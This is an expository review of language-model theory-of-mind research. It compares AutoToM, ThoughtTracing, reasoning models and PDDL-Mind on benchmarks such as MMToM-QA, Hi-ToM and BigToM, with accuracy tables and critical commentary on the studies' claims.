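In one of the paper's examples, a barista named Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy with something else, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor then makes the cappuccino with the milk in the pitcher. The question is whether she believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk.

The first model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, because the story doesn't say whether Noor saw the swap and nothing else in the model indicates whether she did. AutoToM then adds her goal to the model. Someone who wants oat milk is unlikely to pour from a pitcher that she thinks contains almond milk, so the posterior becomes 0.9 for oat and 0.1 for almond.

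To decide whether the larger model is worth keeping, AutoToM computes a utility:

utility = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

H is the entropy of the answer, the same measure of uncertainty that BALI uses to decide when to ask a question. It is 0.693 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.325 for 0.1 and 0.9, so the extra variable reduces the entropy by 0.368. AutoToM keeps the variable if this reduction is larger than the penalty for adding it. The penalty here is only 0.02, so AutoToM keeps it.

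If no further variable helps and the utility is still below −0.693, AutoToM adds the previous timestep and repeats the process. This threshold is low. With three hidden variables, a two-option question reaches it once one answer has a probability of about 0.67. A three-option question reaches it once the leading answer has a probability of about 0.80, if the other two are equally likely.

Stopping early saves a lot of computation on long stories. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark is searching a kitchen for a salmon and is about to open the microwave. Using only the last of the story's 23 timesteps, AutoToM computes a probability of 0.998 that Mark believes the salmon is inside.

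But the utility is higher for confident answers, even when they are wrong. If the larger model had assigned a 0.9 probability to Noor believing the milk was almond milk, the entropy would also have been 0.325, and AutoToM would still have kept that model. Keeping the most confident of several models may even favour overconfident ones.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of such an error. Kofi, a chef, adds peanut butter to a soup, an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking. AutoToM inferred that Kofi had seen the tomato paste and so believed it was in the soup. A user then pointed out that there is nothing in the story about him seeing it, and that the description of his goal should include peanut butter. With those corrections, AutoToM gave the right answer. The researchers use the case to show that a user can find and repair the faulty step, which is an advantage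 over a bare answer, although the user must already suspect that the answer is wrong.

### Three more sets of stories

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and three sets of written stories. Le, Boureau and Nickel published the oldest of the three, ToMi, in 2019. Its 1,000 questions come from templates resembling the Sally and Anne story, in which people enter and leave rooms and move things. Some questions are about where a person will look for an object, and others are about where one person thinks another will look. ToMi also includes questions about where the object really is and where it was at the beginning, to check basic understanding.

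Noor's story comes from BigToM, a 2023 benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues whose 1,200 questions cover more varied situations. In forward questions, the reader learns what a person noticed and predicts what she will believe or do. In backward questions, like the one about Noor, the reader learns what the person did and infers what she believed.

Hi-ToM, which He and colleagues published in 2023, tests reasoning about nested beliefs. The question at order 0 is where an object is, at order 1 where Ana thinks it is, and at order 4 where Ana thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks that Dan thinks it is. The characters also talk to each other. Because the full set was expensive to run, Zhang and colleagues used only 200 questions, 40 of each order.

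Not all of these sets require inverse planning. For ToMi, AutoToM selects a model in which actions only change where things are, and it works out a person's belief from what she saw. This is state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of where things are and who has seen or heard what. Hi-ToM's stories are similar. BigToM's backward questions and the two household sets require a system to reason from actions back to goals and beliefs.

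### Accuracy on the five sets

All the reasoning models in this comparison date from January 2025, and OpenAI's o3-mini ran at its high reasoning setting. Every method used the same written descriptions of the household videos. SimToM is a prompting method that first has the language model reduce the story to what the character knows. SimToM, BIP-ALM, LIMP and AutoToM all used GPT-4o in this comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the average weights each set equally.

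| Method | Average | ToMi | Hi-ToM | BigToM | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 82.43 | 88.30 | 72.50 | 86.92 | 81.44 | 83.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74.18 | 78.00 | 73.50 | 82.83 | 82.56 | 54.00 |
| o3-mini-high | 73.94 | 73.10 | 75.00 | 86.92 | 70.00 | 64.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.05 | 89.40 | 56.50 | 86.25 | 63.44 | 49.67 |
| SimToM | 65.41 | 79.90 | 71.00 | 77.50 | 47.63 | 51.00 |
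| GPT-4o | 63.39 | 77.00 | 50.00 | 82.42 | 63.55 | 44.00 |
| LIMP | 48.94 | 44.60 | 6.50 | 61.67 | 76.60 | 55.33 |
| BIP-ALM | 42.10 | 55.60 | 14.50 | 50.33 | 33.90 | 56.17 |

AutoToM averaged 19 points higher than GPT-4o alone and about 8 points higher than the best reasoning model. But on four of the five sets, at least one reasoning model did as well or better. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead on ToMi, o3-mini tied on BigToM and was ahead on Hi-ToM, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was ahead on MuMA-ToM. These leads were small. On Hi-ToM, for example, o3-mini got five more questions right out of 200. Unlike AutoToM, none of the reasoning models did well on every set.

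Most of AutoToM's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking comes from MMToM-QA. Without that benchmark, AutoToM averages 82.3% and Gemini 79.2%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3. AutoToM's lead over o3-mini shrinks less, from 8.5 points to 6.

AutoToM's lead on MMToM-QA comes mainly from the goal questions. AutoToM scored 96.7% on belief questions and 69.3% on goal questions, while o3-mini scored 88.7% and 40.7%. The other two reasoning models scored about 35% on goal questions, where guessing would give 50%, so they evidently made systematic errors, as GPT-4 had in the original test. This may be partly because prompted models don't apply the convention that people don't want the objects they leave behind.

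BigToM's backward questions are a cleaner test of reasoning from actions to beliefs because they need no such convention. AutoToM scored 75.8% on them, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini scored 76.8% and DeepSeek-R1 78.5%. Explicit inference clearly helped GPT-4o here, and long reasoning helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Long reasoning did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 62.3% overall on these questions and only 47% when the person's belief was false.

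### Hand-built hybrids away from home

Hand-built models can fail badly outside the setting they were made for. On Hi-ToM, BIP-ALM scored 14.5% and LIMP 6.5%. The failure is clearest on the order 0 questions, which ask only where the object is. GPT-4o alone answered 92.5% of them correctly, but BIP-ALM answered 10% and LIMP 5%, although both used GPT-4o. A model with the wrong variables can therefore fail on questions that its underlying language model can answer alone.

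On BigToM, the two systems made opposite mistakes. BIP-ALM scored about 70% when the person's belief was true, but only 32.5% on forward and 24% on backward questions about false beliefs. Its answers seem to have followed the actual situation rather than the person's belief. LIMP scored 77.8% and 90% on the false-belief questions but only 41% and 43% on the true-belief questions, as if its answers treated people as unaware of what had changed.

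Both systems are built around the search for an object, and LIMP handles no more than two levels of belief, so questions about Noor's milk or a chain of four beliefs don't fit their design. Neither result means that Bayesian inference went wrong. Even on MMToM-QA, its own test, BIP-ALM's score fell from 76.7% to 56.2% without the fine-tuned language model.

Prompting methods can also be narrow. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues built SymbolicToM, which keeps a graph of each character's beliefs. It scored 98.6% on ToMi, higher than any method in the table, but it was designed around ToMi's fixed sentence patterns and scored only 44.5% on Hi-ToM, slightly below GPT-4o on its own.

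AutoToM avoids these collapses, though LIMP, the specialist, did better on MuMA-ToM's belief questions, scoring 93.4% to AutoToM's 88.3%. AutoToM was about 10 points ahead on the questions about social goals and about what one person thinks another wants.

### Longer stories, more people, deeper beliefs

Zhang and colleagues pooled the questions from all five sets and sorted them by story length, number of people and depth of recursion (how many beliefs are nested inside one another). They conclude that AutoToM scales well on all three and that the reasoning models' accuracy varies much more. The second claim fits the table above, but the first is harder to assess because pooling mixes difficulty with other differences between the sets.

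Story length alone does not explain why o3-mini failed on the goal questions in MMToM-QA. MMToM-QA has by far the longest stories, and AutoToM's lead is largest there. But the belief questions also come with long stories, and o3-mini got 88.7% of them right.

Measured on whole test sets, AutoToM's advantage over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is smaller with several agents than with one. On BigToM and MMToM-QA, which Zhang and colleagues class as single-agent tests, AutoToM's average is 16.5 points higher. On the three tests with several agents, it is less than 3 points higher. MMToM-QA again contributes a lot to this difference.

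Hi-ToM allows a direct comparison across depths of recursion because its questions differ mainly in how many beliefs they nest. AutoToM handles a nested belief by picking one state of the world that the first person considers possible, treating it as the state she imagines the second person to be facing, and repeating this step for each further person. This keeps the calculation small but ignores the other states she might consider possible.

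| Order of belief | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o3-mini-high | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 55.0 |

AutoToM's accuracy declined more gradually than GPT-4o's as beliefs became more deeply nested, and AutoToM was the most accurate at order 3. At order 4, o3-mini was ahead by 22.5 points. With 40 questions per order, each answer is worth 2.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little, and o3-mini's jump from 60% to 77.5% also suggests that the scores are noisy. Still, these results don't support the idea that explicit inference has its largest advantage when beliefs are most deeply nested.

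SimToM's 71% on Hi-ToM also fits poorly with that idea. SimToM used the same GPT-4o as AutoToM, without probabilities, and scored 1.5 points lower. For stories of this kind, most of the gain seems to come from leaving out what a character doesn't know. The same technique hurt on MuMA-ToM, where SimToM scored 16 points below plain GPT-4o.

### Degrees of confidence

Since AutoToM produces probabilities, Zhang and colleagues could also compare it with the human ratings from Baker and colleagues' maze and food-truck experiments. They described the animations in words and asked the prompted models to rate their confidence in each hypothesis. The table gives correlations with people's average ratings.

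| Judgment | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the maze, full observation | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desires, food trucks | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Beliefs, food trucks | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

In the maze, where everything is visible, o3-mini tracked people's confidence more closely than AutoToM. This is a modest result, because the last-movement heuristic had done about as well in one of the original maze experiments. When the person could see only part of the scene, o3-mini's correlation for beliefs fell to 0.03. It could apparently infer where the person was heading but not what they had expected to find there.

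The test used only six maze scenes and seven food-truck scenes, one from each type in the original experiment, because scenes of the same type were too alike to describe differently. With seven scenes, the difference between AutoToM's 0.73 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 0.60 could easily be chance, while the difference between 0.73 and 0.03 is less likely to be. Zhang and colleagues also wrote into AutoToM's likelihood prompts that people act roughly rationally, but they don't mention giving this hint to the prompted models.

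The pattern does agree with the LIRAS experiment on the full set of food-truck scenes, where the hybrid inferred both beliefs and desires much better than the stronger o3. Two hybrids with different designs therefore beat OpenAI's early-2025 reasoning models at judging a partly informed person.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of AutoToM matter by running versions that each had one part changed. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last two columns are averages per question over all five sets.

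| Version | Average accuracy | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Tokens (thousands) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 82.43 | 83.00 | 81.44 | 10.0 | 27 |
| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 81.15 | 80.83 | 81.67 | 15.3 | 44 |
| Always uses every timestep | 77.92 | 76.17 | 79.33 | 19.0 | 47 |
| Never adds a variable | 77.49 | 79.00 | 77.89 | 9.3 | 24 |
| Always uses a POMDP | 72.59 | 82.67 | 50.78 | 13.1 | 30 |
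| Uses only the last timestep | 69.11 | 76.50 | 78.33 | 6.7 | 16 |

Choosing the type of model for each question helps mainly when the questions vary. A POMDP, which represents one person acting on incomplete information, suits MMToM-QA, so using it for every question there does not lower the score. Doing the same on MuMA-ToM lowers the score by 31 points, because a POMDP cannot represent what one person thinks another wants.

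AutoToM is less accurate and uses nearly twice as many tokens when it considers every timestep. On MMToM-QA, it makes 101 calls per question instead of 18, and its accuracy falls by almost 7 points. This is odd for a Bayesian method, since extra evidence should not make an exact calculation less accurate on average. The drop probably occurs because GPT-4o's local probabilities are rough, and the errors build up when AutoToM multiplies dozens of them. Stopping early therefore limits these errors as well as saving money.

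The version of AutoToM that uses only the last timestep does badly on ToMi and Hi-ToM, as expected, since their stories depend on who left the room earlier. On MMToM-QA it still scores 76.5%, 32 points above GPT-4o alone and 12 above o3-mini. Most of AutoToM's gain on that test therefore comes from estimating how likely the last action is under each answer. Weighing evidence from a long series of actions, which was the original purpose of inverse planning, adds another 6.5 points.

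None of these versions removes the Bayesian calculation. Removing it would mean giving GPT-4o AutoToM's timeline, variables and hypotheses and having it choose the answer directly. The LIRAS experiment included a control of this kind. Without one for AutoToM, the 19-point gain over GPT-4o could come from the timeline, from breaking one hard question into many easy ones, or from combining the answers by Bayes' rule.

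### An outside test and newer backbones

*Social World Models* (2025) introduces S³AP, a method that turns a story into a structured record of the social situation and then has the language model reason step by step from that record. On ParaToMi, a reworded version of ToMi, S³AP with GPT-4o was more accurate than AutoToM and used fewer calls. The researchers caution that this was one test with one backbone model, not a general ranking. The test also suited S³AP, since ToMi's questions depend on who saw what.

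The same study notes that AutoToM often generates a single token per call, so its 27 calls use less compute than they might seem to. That would change if the backbone were a reasoning model that produced a long chain of thought for every small judgment. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tokens the reasoning models used per question, so it is hard to say which approach used less compute.

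AutoToM's gain extends beyond GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released between late 2024 and mid-2025, and each time it outperformed the same model used alone. Its results were also stable: three runs on MMToM-QA averaged 82.56%, with a spread of 0.45 points, so chance does not explain its lead there.

The reasoning models that AutoToM beat are now nearly two years old. *Who Knows What* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same written event descriptions that AutoToM uses for the household videos. GPT-5.4 alone scored 85.5% on MuMA-ToM and 87% on Hi-ToM, outscoring the GPT-4o version of AutoToM on both. On MMToM-QA it scored 73.8%, 9 points below AutoToM's score with a much weaker backbone.

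## Whether longer reasoning makes prompted models more reliable

Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM with reasoning models, but none of these was GPT-4o with reasoning added, so the scores could not show what reasoning contributed. Other experiments test this more directly by switching a model's reasoning on and off, limiting its length, giving it a fixed structure, or changing details of a story to see whether the answer changes when it should.

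### Weighing hypotheses in ordinary sentences

Companies train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A program usually can't check an inference about what a person is thinking. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ThoughtTracing, a procedure that structures a language model's reasoning about a person and doesn't require known correct answers.

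The model first divides the story into steps and notes what the person saw at each one. It then writes four hypotheses about her thoughts, in ordinary sentences, and updates each one at every step. When she acts, the model rates how likely the action is under each hypothesis, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". ThoughtTracing turns these ratings into numbers and scales them to add up to 1.

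Suppose Ana opens the cupboard and the four hypotheses get ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 (made-up numbers). Their weights are then 0.56, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06. If the weights become too uneven, ThoughtTracing resamples by drawing four new hypotheses from the old ones, with probabilities equal to their weights. The best one will probably appear about twice, and the weak ones will probably vanish. If the four become too similar, the model paraphrases them. At the end, it writes a weighted summary for each step, and the model that answers the question receives the story with these summaries inserted.

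ThoughtTracing keeps two ideas from inverse planning: people act on what they have seen and believe, and a hypothesis gains weight when it makes their actions likely. It drops the planner, so nothing calculates how much extra effort a detour would take Ana. It also drops exact Bayesian updating. The model reads Ana's action before it writes the hypotheses, then scores them on that same action. An exact version of the method would correct for this, but the correction needs probabilities that most commercial models do not provide. To answer the question, the model reads the summaries and picks an option, as a prompted model would, rather than using the weights to compute a posterior over the options.

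### What the tracing added

Kim and colleagues tested models on ParaToMi, 249 BigToM questions they had checked with human participants, and 200 text-only questions from MMToM-QA. They also used FANToM, a set of conversations that people leave and rejoin, so that some miss what others say. A model gets credit for a FANToM conversation only if it answers every question about that conversation correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

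| Method | ParaToMi | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 67.0 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, traced | 76.0 | 98.8 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o, traced and step by step | 74.3 | 99.2 | 54.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, traced | 71.3 | 99.2 | 9.4 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 98.0 | 1.9 | 50.0 |
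| Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced | 74.3 | 98.0 | 30.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.3 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, traced | 74.3 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 46.0 |
| o1, high effort | 73.0 | 98.8 | 37.9 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

Tracing raised every model's ParaToMi score by 14 to 20 points. Kim and colleagues write that tracing improves all models on all benchmarks, but Llama lost 3 points on MMToM-QA, and Gemini's BigToM score did not change. On MMToM-QA's goal questions, all four models did worse with tracing alone, scoring between 21% and 38%, below chance. When a person kept seeing an object without taking it, the models tended to write hypotheses that the person was looking for it. GPT-4V had made the same mistake about Mary and the crisps. Writing out hypotheses doesn't correct this mistake if the model that writes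 and rates them is prone to it.

The traced models' lead over reasoning models is also less general than the paper suggests. GPT-4o with tracing beat o1 by 3 points on ParaToMi. On FANToM, GPT-4o with both tracing and step-by-step reasoning beat o1-preview, the best reasoning model on that benchmark, by 10 points. But on MMToM-QA, both o1 and o3-mini at high effort outscored every traced model.

Kim and colleagues tested giving all hypotheses equal weight throughout, a control missing from the AutoToM experiments. For the three models tested, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on ParaToMi, 0 to 6 on FANToM and 2 to 9 on MMToM-QA. Leaving out the notes on what the person saw lowered accuracy on ParaToMi by 13 to 20 points. So on stories about who saw what, most of ThoughtTracing's benefit comes from recording what each person saw, and weighting the hypotheses, the step that resembles Bayes'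 rule, adds a little.

ThoughtTracing's output was also shorter. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with tracing and step-by-step reasoning and o3-mini at medium effort both scored 69%, but GPT-4o used less than half as many output tokens. Output tokens measure only part of the computation, though, because ThoughtTracing calls the model many times per story and the model has to process earlier steps again.

More reasoning sometimes only changed which questions a model got wrong. On ParaToMi, o3-mini scored 64.0% at both low and high effort. At high effort, its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true-belief questions, where the person knows what happened, fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. It apparently treated most people as mistaken. By contrast, o1's true-belief accuracy rose with effort, but only from 37% to 49%.

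### Reasoning on, off and cut short

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four models that answer without long reasoning. It tested them on Hi-ToM, ToMATO (conversations between language models playing roles) and ToMBench (emotions, desires and intentions as well as beliefs). The Qwen3 rows are the fairest comparison because they show the same model with its reasoning on and off. The numbers are accuracy in per cent.

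| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

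Within each family, the reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed, with some large differences. At order 4, where a question nests four beliefs, DeepSeek-V3 got 60.8% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 19.6%.

DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so this alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors. Gong and colleagues therefore varied the amount of reasoning directly. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest reduced its Hi-ToM accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%, but made almost no difference on the other two sets. They also stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its Hi-ToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning.

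A limit on output length is another possible explanation for these results. Gong and colleagues limited models to 2,048 tokens of output wherever they could. That is roughly 8,000 characters at about four characters per token, close to where DeepSeek-R1's errors are concentrated. A model that reached the limit before answering would probably have scored zero on the question, however good its reasoning was. Higher effort would make this more common, and forcing an answer after 1,500 tokens would prevent it.

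Zhang and colleagues' Hi-ToM scores give mixed support to this explanation. In their test, o3-mini at high effort answered 77.5% of the order 4 questions correctly, while its successor o4-mini scored only 24.9% here. A limit that cut off long answers could produce such a gap. But DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly the same in both tests, 17.5% and 19.6%, so its difficulty with nested beliefs probably has some other cause.

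Gong and colleagues also tested whether the models worked backwards from the answer options. Hi-ToM questions list up to 15 containers, and in some transcripts a model went through the list looking for reasons to pick one instead of following the story. Without the list, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. Going through 15 options also uses tokens, so the output limit may account for some of this gain too.

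The researchers then had models reason before seeing the answer options and choosing one. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. Questions in those two benchmarks, such as why one child smiles at another, can have many reasonable answers, so the model may settle on one that isn't listed.

### Small changes to familiar stories

A model that has read thousands of false-belief stories may answer from their usual pattern without working out what the person knows. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 for this. In the usual story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave 98% in a version where Sam could not read, and 87% in one where she had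 filled the bag and written the label herself.

Ullman argues that one such failure can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found a narrower cause for many of the failures with transparent containers. The models did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

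de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's stories, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, the only one whose reasoning they could switch off. On ten of the fourteen questions, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without it.

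Almost every model failed the other four questions, with or without reasoning. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view. Claude's reasoning summary classified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This resembles o3-mini's tendency to treat people as mistaken. But the question is also less clear than Ullman's version, which says that the person looks around the room. Without that detail, Adu might well head for the chest before he notices the flower. Because the test has only one story per alteration, it can reveal a weakness but can't measure how common it is.

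*The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, by Nutchanon Yongsatianchot, measured how steady a model's answers are when irrelevant information changes. The paper, published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), used a task that psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom had given to adults in 2007. In the task, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to another container and rearranges all four. The model has to say how likely Alice is to look first in each container. Only some prompts reveal where the violin went, but this should not affect the answer, because Alice doesn't know.

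People who knew where the violin was rated Alice as 11 percentage points more likely to look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias, giving the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the prompt did not reveal the violin's new location and about 77% when the prompt did, the opposite of the human bias. GPT-4o often answered where the violin might be instead of where Alice would look, or chose the container that now stood where the blue one had been.

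GPT-5's answers are a clear advance in reliability, but the study varied only names, colours, objects and what the prompt revealed. Unlike Ullman, it did not alter the logic of the story. Answering with certainty may also be wrong if the aim is to predict people's answers. When asked what human participants would say, GPT-5 estimated that they would put 80% to 85% on the blue container, but they had put 59% to 71% on it.

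Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, also found a clear difference between older and newer models, using tasks that require a model to act on what it and others know instead of describing it. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks. Later models reached human level when they had to take account of what others knew, but they could take account of their own knowledge only when allowed to write out their reasoning.

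### Whether a model's predictions match its inferences

A model can answer every question in a test correctly and still contradict itself. For example, it might infer from Ana's steps that she wants the mug, but predict that someone who wanted the mug would have walked the other way. A helper that relied on both answers would fetch the mug and then wait for her in the wrong place. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's inferences and predictions agree in this way, which they call consistency.

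In their scenario, Jason stands next to a box, and a basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and he can't see inside. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of what the containers hold, what Jason believes they hold and which fruit he likes, and recorded how likely it thought he was to choose each container. Then they reversed the task, telling GPT-4o which container he chose and asking what he believed, what he liked, or both.

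Suppose Jason believes the apples are in the box and the oranges are in the basket. To use made-up numbers, GPT-4o might predict that he walks to the basket with probability 0.9 if he likes only oranges, 0.1 if he likes only apples, and 0.1 if he likes both. If these three preferences are equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82 that he likes only oranges. Muchovej and colleagues calculated such posteriors from GPT-4o's predictions and correlated them with the inferences it made when asked directly.

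A low correlation could partly reflect different priors. A model that assumes most people like apples would give a different posterior without contradicting itself. Muchovej and colleagues therefore added a looser check. They fed the inferred beliefs and preferences back into the first task and tested only whether GPT-4o predicted the action Jason took. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both measures. The researchers conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than that result supports.

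They also moved the problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and genres replace the fruit. The logic is the same, so the answers should match, but GPT-4o's predictions of actions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78, but those about preferences at only 0.18.

An explicit Bayesian model such as CLIPS passes the coherence test by construction, because it uses the same likelihoods to predict what someone will do and, through Bayes' rule, to infer why they did it. LIMP and AutoToM may fail the test. If their language model is also asked to predict the next action, its prediction may not match its ratings of actions as "likely" or "unlikely".

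A model can pass the coherence test and still be inaccurate, because its likelihoods may be wrong. A planner that assumed people always prefer the longest route would pass, but its inferences about nearly everyone would be wrong. Before fine-tuning, BIP-ALM's answers followed from its own likelihoods, yet it scored well below chance on questions like Mary's. But when a coherent model is wrong, a researcher can trace the error to a particular assumption and correct it.

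The coherence results come from a single model without long reasoning, tested in November 2024. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a reasoning model. The closest evidence is *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which studied how language models update their beliefs about scientific hypotheses as results come in. Without reasoning, the models' updates were inconsistent with one another and often wrong even on simple problems. Reasoning made them much more accurate in a guessing game based on twenty questions, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten updates. The remaining errors were mainly arithmetic mistakes.

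*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that more capable models make decisions that are more consistent with the probabilities they state. A current reasoning model would therefore probably do better than GPT-4o on the test with Jason. That test is harder in one respect, though, because Muchovej and colleagues asked for predictions and inferences in separate prompts, so a model can pass only if it makes the same assumptions about people each time. In the experiments on scientific hypotheses, the model had the hypotheses, priors and evidence in one conversation, so it could apply Bayes' rule to the numbers there.

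## How much of the gap is keeping track of events: the PDDL-Mind test

A prompted model that gives a wrong answer about Ana may have misunderstood the story, lost track of it, or reasoned badly about her. Yi and colleagues separate these three explanations, and they built a system called PDDL-Mind to find out how much each one matters.

The model may misread the events, for example by taking "she strides towards the refrigerator" to mean that she left the kitchen. Or it may understand every sentence but fail at state tracking. In an example from Gong and colleagues, someone moves an object after Owen has left the room, and reasoning models conclude that Owen knows its new location. Finally, the model may have all the facts right and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants or believes.

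Inverse planning addresses only errors in reasoning about mental states. If most wrong answers come from misreading and poor state tracking, a hybrid system could beat a prompted model just by keeping a more accurate record of events.

### How PDDL-Mind keeps the record

PDDL, the planning language in which LIRAS writes its rules, defines an action by its preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and its effects (what it changes). PDDL-Mind uses the same seven actions for every story.

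| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move | She is in the starting room | She is in the new room and has seen the objects in view there |
| Open | She is in the same room as the container | The container is open, and she has seen everything in it |
| Close | She is in the same room, and the container is open | The container is closed |
| Grab | She is where the object is and is not already holding it | She is holding the object and has seen it |
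| Drop | She is holding the object | The object is where she is |
| Tell | None | She has said something, and everyone present hears it |
| Hear | She is present | She has heard the remark |

Answering a question takes three calls to a language model. In the first call, the model lists the people, rooms and objects and describes where everything is at the start. In the second, it translates the story into the seven actions. An ordinary program then carries out the valid actions in order and skips the rest. After each action, the program records what the person has seen and heard so far. In the third call, the model reads this record and the story's account of what the person did, then chooses an answer.

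In one MMToM-QA question, Karen is in a kitchen, where she opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave. The record of what she has seen starts with only the fridge, the table and the microwave. Opening the fridge adds two bowls and a bottle of wine, and opening the microwave adds a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of crisps.

PDDL-Mind does not compute a posterior over goals or beliefs. It has no planner, and its actions have no costs, so it does not measure how far out of her way Karen went. It leaves everything that inverse planning would do with the record to the language model in the third call.

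### What GPT-4o does with a correct record

With GPT-4o, PDDL-Mind scored 88.3% on MMToM-QA, 88.8% on MuMA-ToM and 80.0% on FANToM. AutoToM, with the same backbone, scored about 5 points lower on MMToM-QA and about 7 points lower on MuMA-ToM. The researchers used 50 questions of each type and excluded those they had worked with while designing the actions and prompts.

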